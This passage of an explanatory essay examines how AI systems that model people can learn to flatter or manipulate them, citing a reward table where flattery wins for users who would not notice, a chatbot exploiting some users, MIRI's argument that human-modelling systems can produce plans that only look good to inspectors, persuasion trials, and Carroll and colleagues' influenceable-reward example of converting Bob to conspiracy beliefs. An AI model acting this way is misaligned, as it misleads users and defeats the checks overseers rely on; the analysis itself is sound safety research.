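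| | Value of honesty | Value of flattery | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who would notice | 0.5 | 0.1 | Honest |
| Users who would never notice | 0.6 | 0.9 | Flattering |

Its average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.7, and the share of all users who end up misled rises from 10% to 50%. The chatbot that learned to exploit only 2% of its users had learned to make a similar distinction. The Overcooked agents described earlier also became better at steering people when their partner model learned from prediction.

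According to the *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged safety researchers to prioritise methods that work well without models of humans. One reason they gave is that a system's work is harder to check when the system models people. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and human inspectors approve the plan. Their approval is good evidence that the plan works if the system knows nothing about them, but if it has learned what they like, the plan may only look good.

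As an invented example, suppose half of the candidate plans are good, and inspectors approve every good plan. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved plan has a 91% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of the inspectors raises the approval rate for bad plans to 80%, that chance falls to 56%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system. A bug might make a program that models only trains produce a useless timetable, but it might lead a program that models people to deceive them. Modelling people well is close to being able to manipulate them, so a small design error could lead a system built to model people to manipulate them.

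Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. Even a transport network exists for people to use, and if a system has no information about human wishes, someone else must specify what it should do. Human oversight also tends to give an agent information about its overseers, and an assistant that talks to people all day can hardly avoid modelling them. They conclude that designers should either model people very well or not at all. By that standard, a model tuned for influence is a particularly bad compromise, because it captures how to influence people but not how that influence affects their understanding.

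Chatbots can already influence people strongly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In other studies in the same paper, AI also out-persuaded laypeople and elite competitive debaters.

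These trials measured influence, not how accurately the models represented the people they were talking to. A chatbot may persuade with arguments that work on almost anyone, so its success doesn't show that it represents a particular listener accurately.

### When influence changes what people want

Even a perfect model of people would not determine which influence on them is acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where a person's judgement can change during an interaction. They use a variable $\theta$ to represent the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition model $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ predicts how the agent's actions change $\theta$, and the reward $R_\theta$ depends on the current value of $\theta$.

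In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this and rate it −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates each further one +100. The system can predict all of this correctly and still have to decide whose ratings count: those of Bob as he is or those of the believer he would become. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, including these four:

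| Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | His later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him | His original wishes count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
| Every version of Bob's | Does nothing | It can rarely help when the versions disagree |

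Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people, but not all. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because it counts only the initial −100. It may still offer clickbait, which earns reward immediately but reduces trust later.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight answers either allow undesirable influence or rule out too much. The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. If the same numbers described a student who dislikes a subject until a teacher persuades them to study it, many people would approve. Adding $\theta$ to the world model lets an agent predict such changes, but someone still has to judge whether the influence behind them is legitimate.

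But that judgement depends on accurate predictions. The most cautious rule in the table allows an action only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the agent doing nothing. To apply it, the agent must predict how people change when it leaves them alone. An assistant that talks to all its users never observes this, so its developers would have to withhold it from a random sample of them to find out.
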